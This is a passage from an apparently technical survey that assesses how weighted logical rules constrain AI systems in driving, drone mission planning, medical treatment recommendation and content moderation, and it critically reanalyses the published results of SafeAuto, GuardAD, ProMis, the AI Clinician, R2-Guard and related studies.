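SafeAuto uses a language model that also accepts video. The model describes what the car should do, gives a reason, and then predicts the car's speed and direction. An object detector looks for traffic lights and signs, and GPT-4o summarises the car's recent motion as predicates such as "has been slowing down". The MLN computes the most probable action from these predicates and the model's proposal. If this action contradicts the proposal, the software adds a suggestion such as "The ego vehicle should stop" to the question and runs the model again. For multiple-choice questions, the software removes the options that the MLN rules out.

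GPT-4o drafted the traffic rules from the California Driver Handbook. For BDD-X, a dataset of driving videos with written descriptions of what each driver did, the MLN has 35 formulas, but only ten are traffic rules. Another nine relate the next action to the car's recent motion. The remaining 16 have the form "if the model proposes this action, take it", so the model's proposal counts as evidence for that action.

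The rule with the largest weight on BDD-X is

SolidRedLight ⇒ not Accelerate and not LeftPass and not Yield

A car that drives through a red light at a steady speed satisfies this rule. If the car has been accelerating, one of the motion rules favours continuing over stopping. On the second dataset, DriveLM, the red-light rule forbids only driving fast. Neither set of formulas mentions pedestrians or other vehicles. Both have a predicate for pedestrian-crossing signs, but no formula uses it.

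The table separates the MLN's contribution from those of two other additions. A training loss makes the model's numerical predictions more accurate, and retrieval finds similar past driving scenes and shows them to the model. The "correct" columns give the percentage of actions that match the dataset's answer, and a dash marks a combination without a reported violation rate.

| Version | BDD-X: correct | BDD-X: violations | DriveLM: correct | DriveLM: violations |
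|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 61.75 | 11.64 | 60.58 | 1.03 |
| With the new loss | 61.94 | 8.44 | 63.21 | 1.46 |
| With the new loss and MLN | 62.97 | – | 66.86 | – |
| With the new loss and retrieval | 91.00 | 5.90 | 74.01 | 1.03 |
| With all three | 92.18 | 4.50 | 74.60 | 0.75 |

On BDD-X, retrieval raised accuracy by 29 percentage points and the MLN raised it by about one. The MLN helped compliance more than accuracy, removing nearly a quarter of the violations that remained after the new loss and retrieval were added. But those two additions produced most of the total drop in the violation rate, from 11.64% to 4.50%. On DriveLM, the MLN's improvement amounts to about two fewer violations in 685 test conversations.

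The predicates were more useful for finding similar scenes than for checking rules. Retrieval without them scored 59.9% on BDD-X, slightly below the fine-tuned model alone. Eight of the 20 predicates that describe the situation concern the car's own recent motion. This may explain much of the gain, since a car that has been braking is often still braking in the next frame.

Two further tests show how much the MLN depends on its inputs. Without the model's proposals, the MLN's accuracy on BDD-X fell from 92% to 50%. With the proposals but only the five most common situation predicates, it scored 87.75%, which is worse than having no MLN, so a rule layer with too little information can overrule correct answers.

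The MLN barely changed the predicted speed and direction. With retrieval in use, average errors were the same to two decimal places with and without the MLN. This could be because it corrected so few answers. But the car moves according to the predicted speed and direction, and the experiment doesn't establish that a corrected description such as "stop" led to a corrected speed.

### GuardAD: rules with a short memory

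SafeAuto's traffic rules apply to a single moment and leave out other road users. *GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limitations. If its detectors report that a cyclist ahead is approaching, for example, a rule constrains the car to slow down or stop. An MLN with weighted temporal rules then uses the constraints from the previous four steps to decide which should apply now, so a cyclist who disappears behind a van can still affect the car for a few steps.

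If the proposed action breaks a constraint, GPT-4o generates a warning, and the driving model runs again with the warning in its prompt. GuardAD uses this second output, so the final action can still break the constraint.

The main test used VRU-Accident, a benchmark of recorded accidents. Two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen-3, judged whether each answer would have led to an accident. The table gives the percentage of cases they judged to be accidents for three driving models, one of which is also called DriveLM.

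| Driving model | Judge | No safeguard | SafeAuto | GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 64.1 | 56.1 | 35.6 |
| DriveLM | Qwen-3 | 81.3 | 61.9 | 32.8 |
| Dolphins | GPT-4o | 89.3 | 67.2 | 32.5 |
| Dolphins | Qwen-3 | 92.4 | 75.6 | 41.4 |
| EM-VLM4AD | GPT-4o | 53.9 | 50.0 | 43.1 |
| EM-VLM4AD | Qwen-3 | 56.3 | 52.8 | 49.1 |

GuardAD did best in every row, but its advantage over no safeguard ranged from 7 to 57 percentage points. The two judges' rates for DriveLM without a safeguard also differed by 17 points. Repeating each experiment ten times changed the rates very little, so the results are repeatable, but the judges could still be wrong. GPT-4o both wrote GuardAD's warnings and graded the outcomes, so its grades might have favoured answers that followed its own advice. Qwen-3's grades showed an even larger improvement for DriveLM, so this probably doesn't explain the whole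 effect. Neither judge could observe what would have happened next, because a recording doesn't change when the model chooses a different action.

By GPT-4o's verdicts, DriveLM without a safeguard had 6,413 accidents over the ten repetitions, and only 1,395 of them involved a broken traffic rule. SafeAuto reduced accidents involving broken rules to 617 but barely changed the number of other accidents, from 5,018 to 4,997. GuardAD reduced accidents involving broken rules to 369 and those caused by other road users' sudden movements from 1,316 to 451. Nearly half of the accidents that remained with GuardAD were in a mixed category that includes detector errors and misread instructions. A rule layer that contains only traffic law would therefore miss most of the accidents in this test, even if it worked perfectly.

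### Asking again or taking control

Zhang, Yue and colleagues also used the DriveLM model to compare responses to a violation. The accident rates and task scores below come from GPT-4o.

| Response to a violation | Judged accident rate (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.1 | 42.4 |
| Ask the model again, with a warning | 35.6 | 52.2 |
| Remove forbidden actions and take the model's best remaining choice | 40.3 | 51.2 |
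| Force a cautious action, such as stopping | 28.7 | 38.2 |

Forcing a cautious action prevented the most accidents but lowered the task score below that of the unprotected model. Zhang, Yue and colleagues consider this too conservative to be practical. Their objection is reasonable for routine driving, but less so when a pedestrian is about to step in front of the car.

Removing forbidden actions prevents the model from choosing them, and it lowered the task score by only one point compared with warning the model and asking again. But the accident rate was almost five points higher with removal, perhaps because a warning leads the model to reconsider the whole scene. A system could ask again first, then block the second answer if it still breaks a constraint. This would keep most of the flexibility of asking again and guarantee compliance with the constraints that GuardAD detects.

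The safeguard also raised DriveLM's average response time from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds on a server with eight data-centre graphics processors. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 25 metres in 1.77 seconds. Most of this delay comes from the driving model itself, so a faster rule layer would not solve the problem. The average includes scenes without a violation, where the model answers only once, so the delay is probably longer in dangerous scenes.

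The CARLA driving simulator is a more realistic test than judging recordings because the model's actions affect what happens next. In CARLA, GuardAD raised the share of routes the car completed successfully from 8.46% to 12.32%, a relative improvement of 46%, but the car still failed on about seven of every eight routes. The result is weak evidence of how much a safeguard would help a competent driving system.

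### Thirteen collisions against eight

In GuardAD's test with a physical vehicle, an experienced driver operated the vehicle in a laboratory while it was connected to a CARLA scene in which a pedestrian suddenly runs into the lane. Zhang, Yue and colleagues recorded what the driver saw and later gave the recordings to the models, so neither DriveLM nor GuardAD drove the vehicle. In 20 trials per condition, the human driver had seven collisions (35%), DriveLM had 13 (65%) and DriveLM with GuardAD had eight (40%).

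The models were scored as having a "collision" if they gave no stop command in the 2.5 seconds before the marked moment of impact. This scoring doesn't account for whether the command came early enough to stop the car. It also doesn't penalise unnecessary stops, so a program that always ordered a stop would have had no collisions.

The difference between 13 and eight collisions is also weak statistical evidence. If GuardAD had no effect and the 21 collisions fell at random among the 40 trials, a gap of five or more in either direction would occur about 20% of the time (Fisher's exact test). An approximate 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from −5 to 55 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or none.

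This calculation treats the two sets of trials as separate. If both conditions used the same 20 recordings, the strongest result would be that GuardAD prevented five collisions and caused none. If GuardAD had no effect, the chance of all five changes being in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06, which is still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison with the human driver is even less conclusive, because the two differ by only one collision.

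### Airspace rules for drones

*Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2023) puts probabilities on the facts and leaves the rules strict, whereas SafeAuto and GuardAD put weights on their rules. Its system, ProMis, calculates the probability that a drone would comply with the airspace rules at each point on a map. ProMis uses a version of ProbLog that also accepts continuous quantities such as distances.

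A shortened version of their example program, with simpler names, looks like this:

```
0.1::fog; 0.9::clear.
visible(X) :- fog, distance(X, operator) < 250.
visible(X) :- clear, distance(X, operator) < 500.
permit(X) :- over(X, park).
permit(X) :- distance(X, main_road) < 15.
allowed(X) :- permit(X), visible(X), can_return(X).
```

The first line means the weather is either foggy or clear. The drone must stay where the operator can see it, fly over a park or close to a main road, and have enough battery to return.

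The distances are uncertain because the map data come from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain. ProMis makes many copies of the map, shifts each feature by a random amount, and measures the distance to the nearest road in every copy. The average and spread of these measurements define a probability distribution. Suppose a point lies 400 metres from the operator, and its distance to a main road averages 12 metres with a standard deviation of 3. The road is within 15 metres with probability 0.84. The operator can see the drone only in clear weather, which has probability 0.9. If there is no park nearby and the battery is certain to last, the drone complies with probability 0.84 × 0.9 ≈ 0.76.

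Designers can change a policy without retraining anything. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2025) gives a later example, in which changing only the final rule lets a drone fly out of the operator's sight wherever it has a permit. The system in that paper also adds a neural network that compares satellite images to find places where the map is out of date. The network missed some construction sites but found a building that OpenStreetMap lacked.

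ProMis evaluates each point separately, so it can divide the work among several processors and still give exact answers for most rules, though some calculations with continuous quantities, such as the battery rule, need sampling. A 200 × 200 grid has 40,000 points, and doubling the resolution in both directions quadruples that number. Kohaut and colleagues say computing time limits the system's use in changing scenes. They reduce the work by placing more points where the probability changes sharply, such as near the edge of a no-fly zone, and fewer elsewhere.

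### Planning routes over Paris

In *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design*, Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues (2025) add a "constitutional language" that puts legal rules and practical goals in the same program. They planned routes over 169 square kilometres of Paris, balancing compliance against noise, energy use, radio reception and the risk of injuring people on the ground. One rule keeps drones more than 200 metres from government offices and embassies. Others depend on altitude, the time of day and the operator's licence.

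A planned route gets clearance if its average probability of compliance exceeds a chosen threshold. Averaging is a poor test for safety because a route can score well overall even if part of it breaks the rules. With a check every five metres, a one-kilometre route has about 200 points. If ten of them lie inside an embassy's no-fly zone and the rest are certain to comply, the average is still 0.95. Designers could prevent this by also setting a minimum probability for every point.

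Even routes that put compliance first did not comply reliably under a standard licence. The published clearance rates imply an average compliance probability of about 0.79 for these routes and 0.62 for routes that balanced all the goals. An expanded licence removes every rule in the example except the one about government buildings and embassies, which raises the balanced routes' probability to about 0.93 without making the flights any safer.

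The Paris program also shows how a readable rule can be wrong. It has separate clauses for flights below 100, 200 and 300 metres, and opens more of the city to drones at higher altitudes. But a drone at 50 metres is also below 300 metres, so the most permissive clause applies to it and the stricter ones have no effect. The published maps differ by altitude, so the code that produced them probably differed from this program.

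Preparing the map and finding initial routes took minutes, but searching for better ones took orders of magnitude longer. Kohaut and colleagues therefore propose planning a network of routes in advance. Such a network can't account for a crowd that gathers after planning. The study didn't include any flights.

### A drone that allows for its own errors

A drone doesn't always follow its planned path exactly. In *The Constitutional Controller*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025) add a model of this error to ProMis. They recorded test flights and trained a neural network to predict how far the drone would stray at a given speed, heading and controller setting. The Constitutional Controller then averages the probability of compliance over the places where the drone might be.

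Suppose a drone must stay 10 centimetres from an obstacle and its planned path passes the obstacle at 15 centimetres. If the drone's sideways error has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres at low speed, it keeps the required distance with probability 0.99. If the standard deviation grows to 10 centimetres at high speed, the probability drops to 0.69. ProMis would treat the path as equally safe at both speeds.

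The planner chooses the path with the lowest total cost, where each point costs

−2 × ln P(compliance) + travel time

The route planner adds a penalty of 0.02 for travel through a point where the drone complies with probability 0.99, and 0.74 where that probability is 0.69. Even at a compliance probability of 0.01, the penalty is only 9.2, so the planner would choose a probable violation over a long enough detour, although the individual rules are strict. Requiring a minimum compliance probability at every point would prevent this.

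Kohaut, Divo and colleagues tested the controller on a Crazyflie, a very small four-rotor drone, in a laboratory. Coloured blocks stood for parts of the airspace. The drone had to avoid flying over red blocks, keep its distance from yellow ones and stay below 0.8 metres per second over green ones. An image-segmentation model located the blocks, and a tracking system measured the drone's position.

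The drone made 15 flights at each of three speeds with each system. With ProMis it crashed in 11 of 45 flights, all at the highest speed, because the planner always chose a narrow path between yellow blocks. With the Constitutional Controller it took wider paths when necessary and never crashed. In a second test, where the controller could also choose the speed, the drone slowed down for the green blocks and then sped up again.

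At the highest speed, the drone crashed in none of 15 flights with the controller, compared with 11 of 15 without it. This is strong evidence that the controller helped, but weaker evidence that it is safe in absolute terms, because the true crash rate at that speed could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. The tests also involved one small drone and a few stationary obstacles, with no pedestrians, wind or other aircraft. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues write that designers may need to recalibrate the balance between compliance and travel time whenever they add another source of error to the model.

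### Hard limits on robots

For many physical hazards, engineers already have methods that don't use weights. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes frameworks that keep a robot out of a defined set of unsafe physical states, and reports successful deployments on autonomous vehicles, drones, four-legged robots and space robots.

The caregiving robot system in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) combines hard limits with soft preferences. A control barrier function enforces hard limits, such as keeping the robot's hand 30 centimetres away from a human. The function measures how far the robot is from an unsafe state, and the controller allows only commands that keep the function's value at or above zero. Soft preferences include not blocking the user's view.

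Temporal logic can impose similar limits on a whole plan. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) studies robot planning under hard constraints, such as never putting a block on top of a fragile one. A plan that breaks the constraint at any step is invalid. GuardAD's weighted rules cover only the last four steps, and one rule can outweigh another. The rules in ProMis and its extensions don't represent time, so they can't express a limit such as "stay over the park for at most five minutes".

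A fair comparison between weighted rules and temporal logic would give both methods the same detectors, rules and scenes. GuardAD addresses only part of this question because it compares ways of responding to a violation while keeping the logic fixed. Forcing a cautious action prevented more accidents than querying the model again, but it impaired task performance.

This suggests giving the delivery robot hard limits on its distance from people and its speed near them, because it can measure both directly. Probabilities are more useful when the condition is uncertain, such as whether someone is behind a half-open door. Neither method protects a person the detectors have missed, unless the robot also treats unseen areas as possibly occupied.

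### What reached the physical world

The table groups the results by where the tests took place. Recorded data can show whether a system proposes a better action, but not what would happen after the system took it. For example, a sudden stop might save a pedestrian but cause a rear-end collision.

| System | Recorded or map data | Simulation | Physical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAuto | Violations on BDD-X fell from 5.9% to 4.5% when the MLN was added | – | – |
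| GuardAD | Judged accidents with DriveLM fell from 64.1% to 35.6% | Successful routes rose from 8.5% to 12.3% | A person drove, and the models judged recordings of a simulated scene |
| ProMis | Compliance maps for several locations | – | 11 crashes in 45 drone flights |
| Constitutional language | Routes over Paris | – | – |
| Constitutional Controller | – | – | No crashes in 45 drone flights |

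The evidence for other systems has similar gaps. Probabilistic logic shields reduced violations in simulated games, World2Rules classified recorded and constructed runway scenarios, and Ye and colleagues' system assessed photographs of a robot but did not control it.

Of these systems, only the drones were controlled by a planner that used the rules. That experiment is good evidence that modelling the drone's own errors helps, since both planners had the same airspace rules and only one had the error model. It doesn't measure the benefit of the rules, because no drone flew without them.

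## Results in medicine

A weighted rule can help medical software predict that two drugs interact, or it can stop the software from recommending them together. Most medical studies of weighted rules concern prediction. The few systems that use rules to limit treatment rely mainly on hard limits, and the evidence for them comes from past records.

### Predicting drug interactions and side effects

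Sridhar, Fakhraei and Getoor (2016), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Collective Similarity-based Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction*, used PSL to predict which drugs interact. They wrote seven rules of the same form, one for each way of measuring how similar two drugs are:

Similar(A, B) and Interacts(B, C) ⇒ Interacts(A, C)

If drugs A and B have a similarity of 0.8 and B certainly interacts with C, the rule is fully satisfied when Interacts(A, C) is at least 0.8. Predictions can also support each other, because a probable interaction between A and C is evidence about other drugs that resemble A. The system learned the rules' weights from known interactions.

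The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a method ranks real interactions above other pairs. INDI is an earlier system that doesn't use one prediction as evidence for another.

| Interactions | INDI | PSL, separate predictions | PSL, linked predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 807 drugs, pairs that share a metabolic enzyme | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 807 drugs, other pairs | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
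| 315 drugs from the database DrugBank | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Linking the predictions more than doubled the score on the hardest task, but the best F1 score there was only 0.40, so at least 60% of the alarms were false or the system missed at least 60% of the interactions. That is good enough for choosing which drug pairs to test in a laboratory, the use Sridhar and colleagues had in mind, but not for blocking prescriptions. Like the robot's learned weights, the system's weights don't reflect how much harm an interaction could do.

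Other researchers have used weighted rules to find reports of side effects in medical papers. Natarajan, Bangera and colleagues, in *Markov Logic Networks for Adverse Drug Event Extraction from Text*, used an MLN for this. Odom, Bangera and colleagues, in *Extracting Adverse Drug Events from Text using Human Advice*, combined expert advice with a small set of examples, 39 true drug–event pairs and 1,482 false ones. One piece of advice was that a sentence saying a drug causes an event is evidence of a side effect. At each training step, the system adjusts its score for a pair by

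α × (y − P) + (1 − α) × (n₊ − n₋)

Here y is 1 for a true pair and 0 for a false one, P is the current predicted probability, and α sets the weight of the data relative to the advice. There are n₊ pieces of advice for the pair and n₋ against it. The method outperformed three others that learned without advice. It also gave a 98.5% probability that bisphosphonates, a class of bone drugs, cause acute kidney failure. The reference database listed this pair as false, but Odom and colleagues found a published paper that supports it.

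When one piece of advice favours a pair and another opposes it, the two cancel out and the result depends only on the data. This is sensible for reading ambiguous sentences but would be a poor way to handle a warning that a drug could kill the patient. The researchers also wrote the advice themselves, "as English speakers" and not as clinicians.

Using such predictions to limit treatment requires a different kind of evidence. *Demand-Driven Clustering in Relational Domains for Predicting Adverse Drug Events* (2012) suggests that a model could help doctors avoid giving a drug to the patients at highest risk, if the model first proved accurate in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study.

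### Diagnosing diabetes

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, tested logical neural networks, which learn weights and thresholds for human-written rules. One of their rules predicts diabetes if glucose and body mass index are both high. Each weight applies to one condition within a rule. If the glucose condition has weight 3 and the body mass condition has weight 2, a shortfall of 0.1 in the truth of the glucose condition lowers the rule's result by 0.3, and the same shortfall in the body mass condition lowers it by 0.2, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1.

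The data came from 768 women from the Pima, a Native American group with high rates of diabetes. The two best rule models were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the best conventional model, a random forest. On a test set of 154 women, that gap is about five patients. The comparison may also be unfair, because the two kinds of model were probably tested differently. The rule models' accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of patients out of 154, but the conventional models' accuracies don't.

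The published figures imply that 55 of the 154 women had diabetes. The rule model with the highest precision flagged 33 women, 29 of them correctly, but missed 26 who had diabetes. Another model required a family history of diabetes, high insulin and a minimum age, all three together, and found only two of the 55. The readable rules made the cause of that failure easy to see, which is an advantage, but none of these models restricted what a doctor could prescribe.

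### Four rules for treating sepsis

The best documented attempt to limit treatment recommendations concerns sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The AI Clinician is a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) followed the AMLAS guidance to define four hazardous decisions, then used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, to count how often human clinicians had made them.

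| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Blood pressure at most 55, low pressure in the central veins | No fluids | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| Normal blood pressure, but signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluids | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

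Blood pressure here is the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. The rules are unweighted, since a decision either meets the description or doesn't. The system's original reward depended only on whether the patient survived for 90 days. Festor and colleagues first used the rules as tests, then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. This penalty acts as a weight and makes the rules soft.

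Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, and the version retrained with a penalty recommended 18,929. The often quoted 12% reduction compares the retrained system with clinicians. Compared with the original system, the penalty reduced hazardous recommendations by about 6%.

The rules slightly changed what a medical system recommended. Because the penalty is finite, the system can still recommend a hazardous dose when it estimates the benefit at more than 30 points. A filter on the finished system could have removed all 18,929 hazardous recommendations, because each rule depends only on the dose and on measurements in the record.

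These counts come from the training data, and the same four rules defined both the penalty and the safety score. The counts show better compliance with the rules, but they don't show that patients' health would improve. Festor and colleagues did not assess whether patients who received the hazardous treatments had worse outcomes, and they describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that isn't ready for real use.

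### Limits on drug combinations

Some systems choose a whole list of drugs, and interactions depend on which drugs appear together. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) imposes a hard limit on the number of interacting pairs. An existing model scores 151 drugs for each patient, and an optimiser picks whichever list within the limit has the highest total score.

The usual alternative is to repair a drug list one conflict at a time. Suppose a drug with a score of 10 interacts with three others, which have scores of 6, 5 and 4. Dropping the lower-scoring drug in each interacting pair leaves only the first drug, for a total of 10. Choosing the drugs jointly drops the first and keeps the other three, for a total of 15.

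On records from MIMIC-III, joint selection matched doctors' prescriptions slightly better than the repair methods did. At the strictest of the three main limits, its overlap score was 0.403, compared with 0.396 for the best repair method and 0.379 for the simplest. The score is the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 would be perfect agreement.

"Strict" is relative here, because the limit allows 8% of the drug pairs in a list to interact. The lists contain about 27 drugs, or 351 pairs, so a list can include 28 known interactions and still pass. Every interaction counts the same, whether it causes mild nausea or a fatal bleed. Agarwal and colleagues say that they use "safety" to mean only meeting this benchmark limit, not clinical safety.

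*Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) comes closer to weighted safety rules. It weights each interaction by severity, keeps the combined score below a limit, and separately bans any drug that its rules class as contraindicated (unsuitable for that patient). But a limit on a weighted total can still let a serious interaction through. For example, with a limit of 10, a list with one severe interaction weighted 8 passes, while a list with eleven mild ones weighted 1 each fails. Designers can prevent this by also banning the worst pairs. When two drugs on a list conflict, the system removes the lower-scoring one, the approach that did worst in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison.

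Two other systems show the same division between hard rules for treatment and soft rules for research. *CORE-Acu* (2026) checks a language model's acupuncture prescriptions against a database of forbidden combinations. The model must revise any prescription that contains a violation, and after a fixed number of failed attempts the system uses a default. *MedRule-KG* (2025), which is meant for early drug discovery rather than for treating patients, uses truth values between 0 and 1 and penalises pairs of compounds that share a known toxicity.

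### One patient, two guidelines

*Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* notes that most clinical guidelines focus on a single disease, although about one person in three has at least two chronic conditions. Rules taken from separate guidelines can therefore conflict when applied to the same patient.

*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) looked for conflicting advice in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. Language models translated the guidelines into logical rules, an expert corrected the errors, and a solver compared the rules in pairs. Only 37 pairs gave opposing advice for exactly the same patients. Another 2,442 pairs conflicted only for patients who met both rules' conditions.

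Xie and Du use hard logic without weights. In one of their examples, a guideline recommends a drug for people with type 2 diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function, but another rule forbids it for people whose low blood pressure is causing symptoms. Their system detects the conflict and leaves the decision to a clinician.

A weighted system would settle it automatically. Suppose the kidney rule has weight 2 and the blood pressure rule has weight 2.5. For a patient with both conditions, Markov logic gives

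P(prescribe) = e² / (e² + e²·⁵) ≈ 0.38

PSL with squared hinges gives Prescribe a value of 2/4.5 ≈ 0.44. If the software treats this as a share of the normal dose, the patient gets a little under half. A clinician could reasonably reject that, because neither guideline recommends a reduced dose for this patient. The low blood pressure is also an immediate danger, whereas the kidney benefit builds up over years, so it makes more sense to correct the blood pressure first and then reconsider the drug. A rule layer that chooses only between prescribing and not prescribing today cannot recommend that.

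The result gets worse if the patient also has heart failure, for which cardiology guidelines recommend the same drug. Adding that recommendation as a rule with weight 2 raises the probability of prescribing to 0.82. The drug does have an extra benefit for this patient, but the patient's blood pressure is still too low. Duplicate rules have a similar effect, with less justification, because each copy adds its full weight in Markov logic. Xie and Du found 16 pairs of exact duplicates.

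Compromise is sometimes appropriate, as when a weighted rule could help choose an infusion rate from the sensible values between zero and the maximum. But for this drug and this patient, the contraindication should take priority over the recommendation, and a clinician should decide on any exception.

Translation errors are a separate risk. Before the expert's corrections, about a fifth of the translated rules were wrong. The most common error was omitting a condition that the guideline gave only in a section heading, such as "treatment for type 2 diabetes". A rule missing that condition would apply to people without diabetes, and no weight would make it correct. Even with these errors, the automated system scored an F1 of 0.86 at finding conflicts. GPT-5, the best of four language models working alone, scored 0.30, though newer models might do better.

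### What has reached patients

The table sets out how each of the main studies used its rules.

| Study | Type of rule | Use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sridhar and colleagues | Soft, learned weights | Predicts drug interactions | Retrospective, drug databases |
| Odom and colleagues | Soft advice | Finds side effects in papers | Retrospective, published abstracts |
| Lu and colleagues | Soft, learned weights | Predicts diabetes | Retrospective, 768 patients |
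| Festor and colleagues | Unweighted rules with a fixed penalty | Changes recommended doses | Retrospective, intensive care records |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Hard limit on a count | Changes recommended drugs | Retrospective, intensive care records |
| Xie and Du | Hard | Finds conflicts between guidelines | Analysis of 12 guidelines, no patients |

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published prospective trial or clinical deployment of weighted logical rules as a safety constraint on treatment. The evidence is better for electronic alerts, which are simpler. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, a study of 12 British guidelines, cites systematic reviews in which such alerts improved prescribing.

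*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* extends the sepsis work from records to a physical simulation, in which clinicians received AI recommendations, some of them deliberately unsafe. It studied how people respond to bad advice, not whether rules can prevent it.

### Exceptions and missing records

Clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated in 53.7% of the cases that Festor and colleagues counted. A rule that experts break this often may be missing an exception. These decisions were more common in patients with less organ failure, so clinicians may have tolerated low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Festor and colleagues also tried to exclude dying patients who were no longer receiving active treatment, but they expect that some remained.

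The rule against high doses of vasopressor has exceptions too. After some brain haemorrhages, doctors keep blood pressure high because the arteries in the brain have narrowed. A hard filter would block this treatment unless the rule listed the diagnosis as an exception and the diagnosis was in the record when the software checked.

Much of what matters in treatment is missing from the data or the rules. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* gives the example of a clinician's overall impression of the patient, which influences treatment but doesn't appear in the data. Agarwal and colleagues' interaction limit also leaves out allergies, doses and organ function.

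Software can also treat a missing value as a real one. The diabetes data include women with a blood pressure, glucose level or body mass index of zero. No living person has such values, so these zeros must stand for missing measurements, and many of the zeros for insulin probably do too. In the model that missed 26 of 55 cases, both routes to a diagnosis include high insulin, so a woman whose insulin nobody measured looks less likely to have diabetes.

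*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) adds terms to logic networks to account for unobserved data. These terms can improve a prediction, but a prescribing rule also needs a safe default. If no allergy is recorded, the software should ask about allergies, because under the closed-world assumption it would conclude that the patient has none and allow the prescription.

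### Who answers for a weight

Festor and colleagues chose the 30-point penalty by trial and error, because it was large enough to change the system's behaviour. This is reasonable in an experiment, but in a hospital the penalty would determine how much of a patient's estimated chance of survival the system would give up to avoid a hazardous dose. Applying the same penalty to an untreated drop in blood pressure and an overdose of fluids would also rank them as equally serious, which is a medical judgment.

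*Dynamic Bayesian networks for prediction of health status and treatment effect* presents a leukaemia model in which some probabilities "must be guesstimated by the medical expert" because no data are available. The model also lacks newer drugs that current guidelines recommend. Someone therefore has to be responsible for both choosing and revising the probabilities.

Even a rule without weights contains numbers that experts can dispute. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that doctors treating sepsis traditionally aimed for an average blood pressure above 65, but using the same target for every patient increasingly looks wrong. In the intensive care simulation, an independent panel of specialists checked which recommendations counted as unsafe. A hospital could use a similar panel to approve thresholds and penalties.

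As with the delivery robot, experts find it easier to judge cases than raw weights. The panel could decide, for example, whether a patient with diabetes, kidney disease and symptoms of low blood pressure should get the drug today. It would need to review those cases again whenever retraining changes the weights.

*Lung Cancer Assistant* (Sesen, Peake and colleagues, 2014) describes a prototype that offers guideline-based and probabilistic advice on the same platform. Showing the two separately would let a doctor see when a guideline forbids a treatment that the statistical estimate favours. A single weighted score would hide this disagreement from the doctor, who is best placed to resolve it. Doctors remain responsible for the prescriptions they sign, but they can't fairly answer for a trade-off they can't see.

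## Results in content moderation and language-model guardrails

Content moderators, like prescribing software, can let something harmful through or block something harmless. Researchers applied weighted rules to this problem before chatbots needed guardrails. In *A Socio-linguistic Model for Cyberbullying Detection*, Tomkins, Getoor and colleagues (2018) used PSL to find bullying in tweets by or about people under 18.

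Some of their rules concern wording. An insult in a tweet that says "you" counts as evidence of bullying, while an insult about "them" counts against it. Other rules concern relationships. Two users are probably friends if one follows the other or mentions them in friendly tweets. A message between friends that mixes insults with teasing words is probably teasing. PSL infers friendships and bullying together, so evidence about one can change what it infers about the other.

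Truth values between 0 and 1 also helped with disputed labels. Three people labelled each of 1,798 tweets as bullying, maybe bullying or not bullying, and their agreement was only 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the disputed tweets and giving them intermediate values, instead of discarding them, raised the average F1 score from 56.0% to 58.7%. The best model reached 63.2%. Because the labels were so unreliable, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error came from the model rather than the labels.

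### R2-Guard: combining category scores

Moderation models such as LlamaGuard score a text separately for categories such as self-harm, violence and hate. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) combines 35 of these scores, from four existing detectors, with 52 weighted rules. Thirty-five of the rules link a category directly to "unsafe", as in SelfHarm ⇒ Unsafe. The other 17 relate categories to each other, as in SelfHarmInstructions ⇒ SelfHarm.

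The detectors also supply an overall estimate that the text is unsafe. If pᵢ is the detectors' probability for statement i, a possible world μ gets the score

F(μ) = Π [pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)] × exp(Σ wⱼ sⱼ(μ))

Here μᵢ is 1 if statement i is true in that world and 0 otherwise, and sⱼ(μ) is 1 if the world satisfies rule j and 0 otherwise. The exponential is the usual Markov logic score, and the product measures how well the world fits the detectors' scores. As before, dividing by the total over all worlds turns each world's score into a probability.

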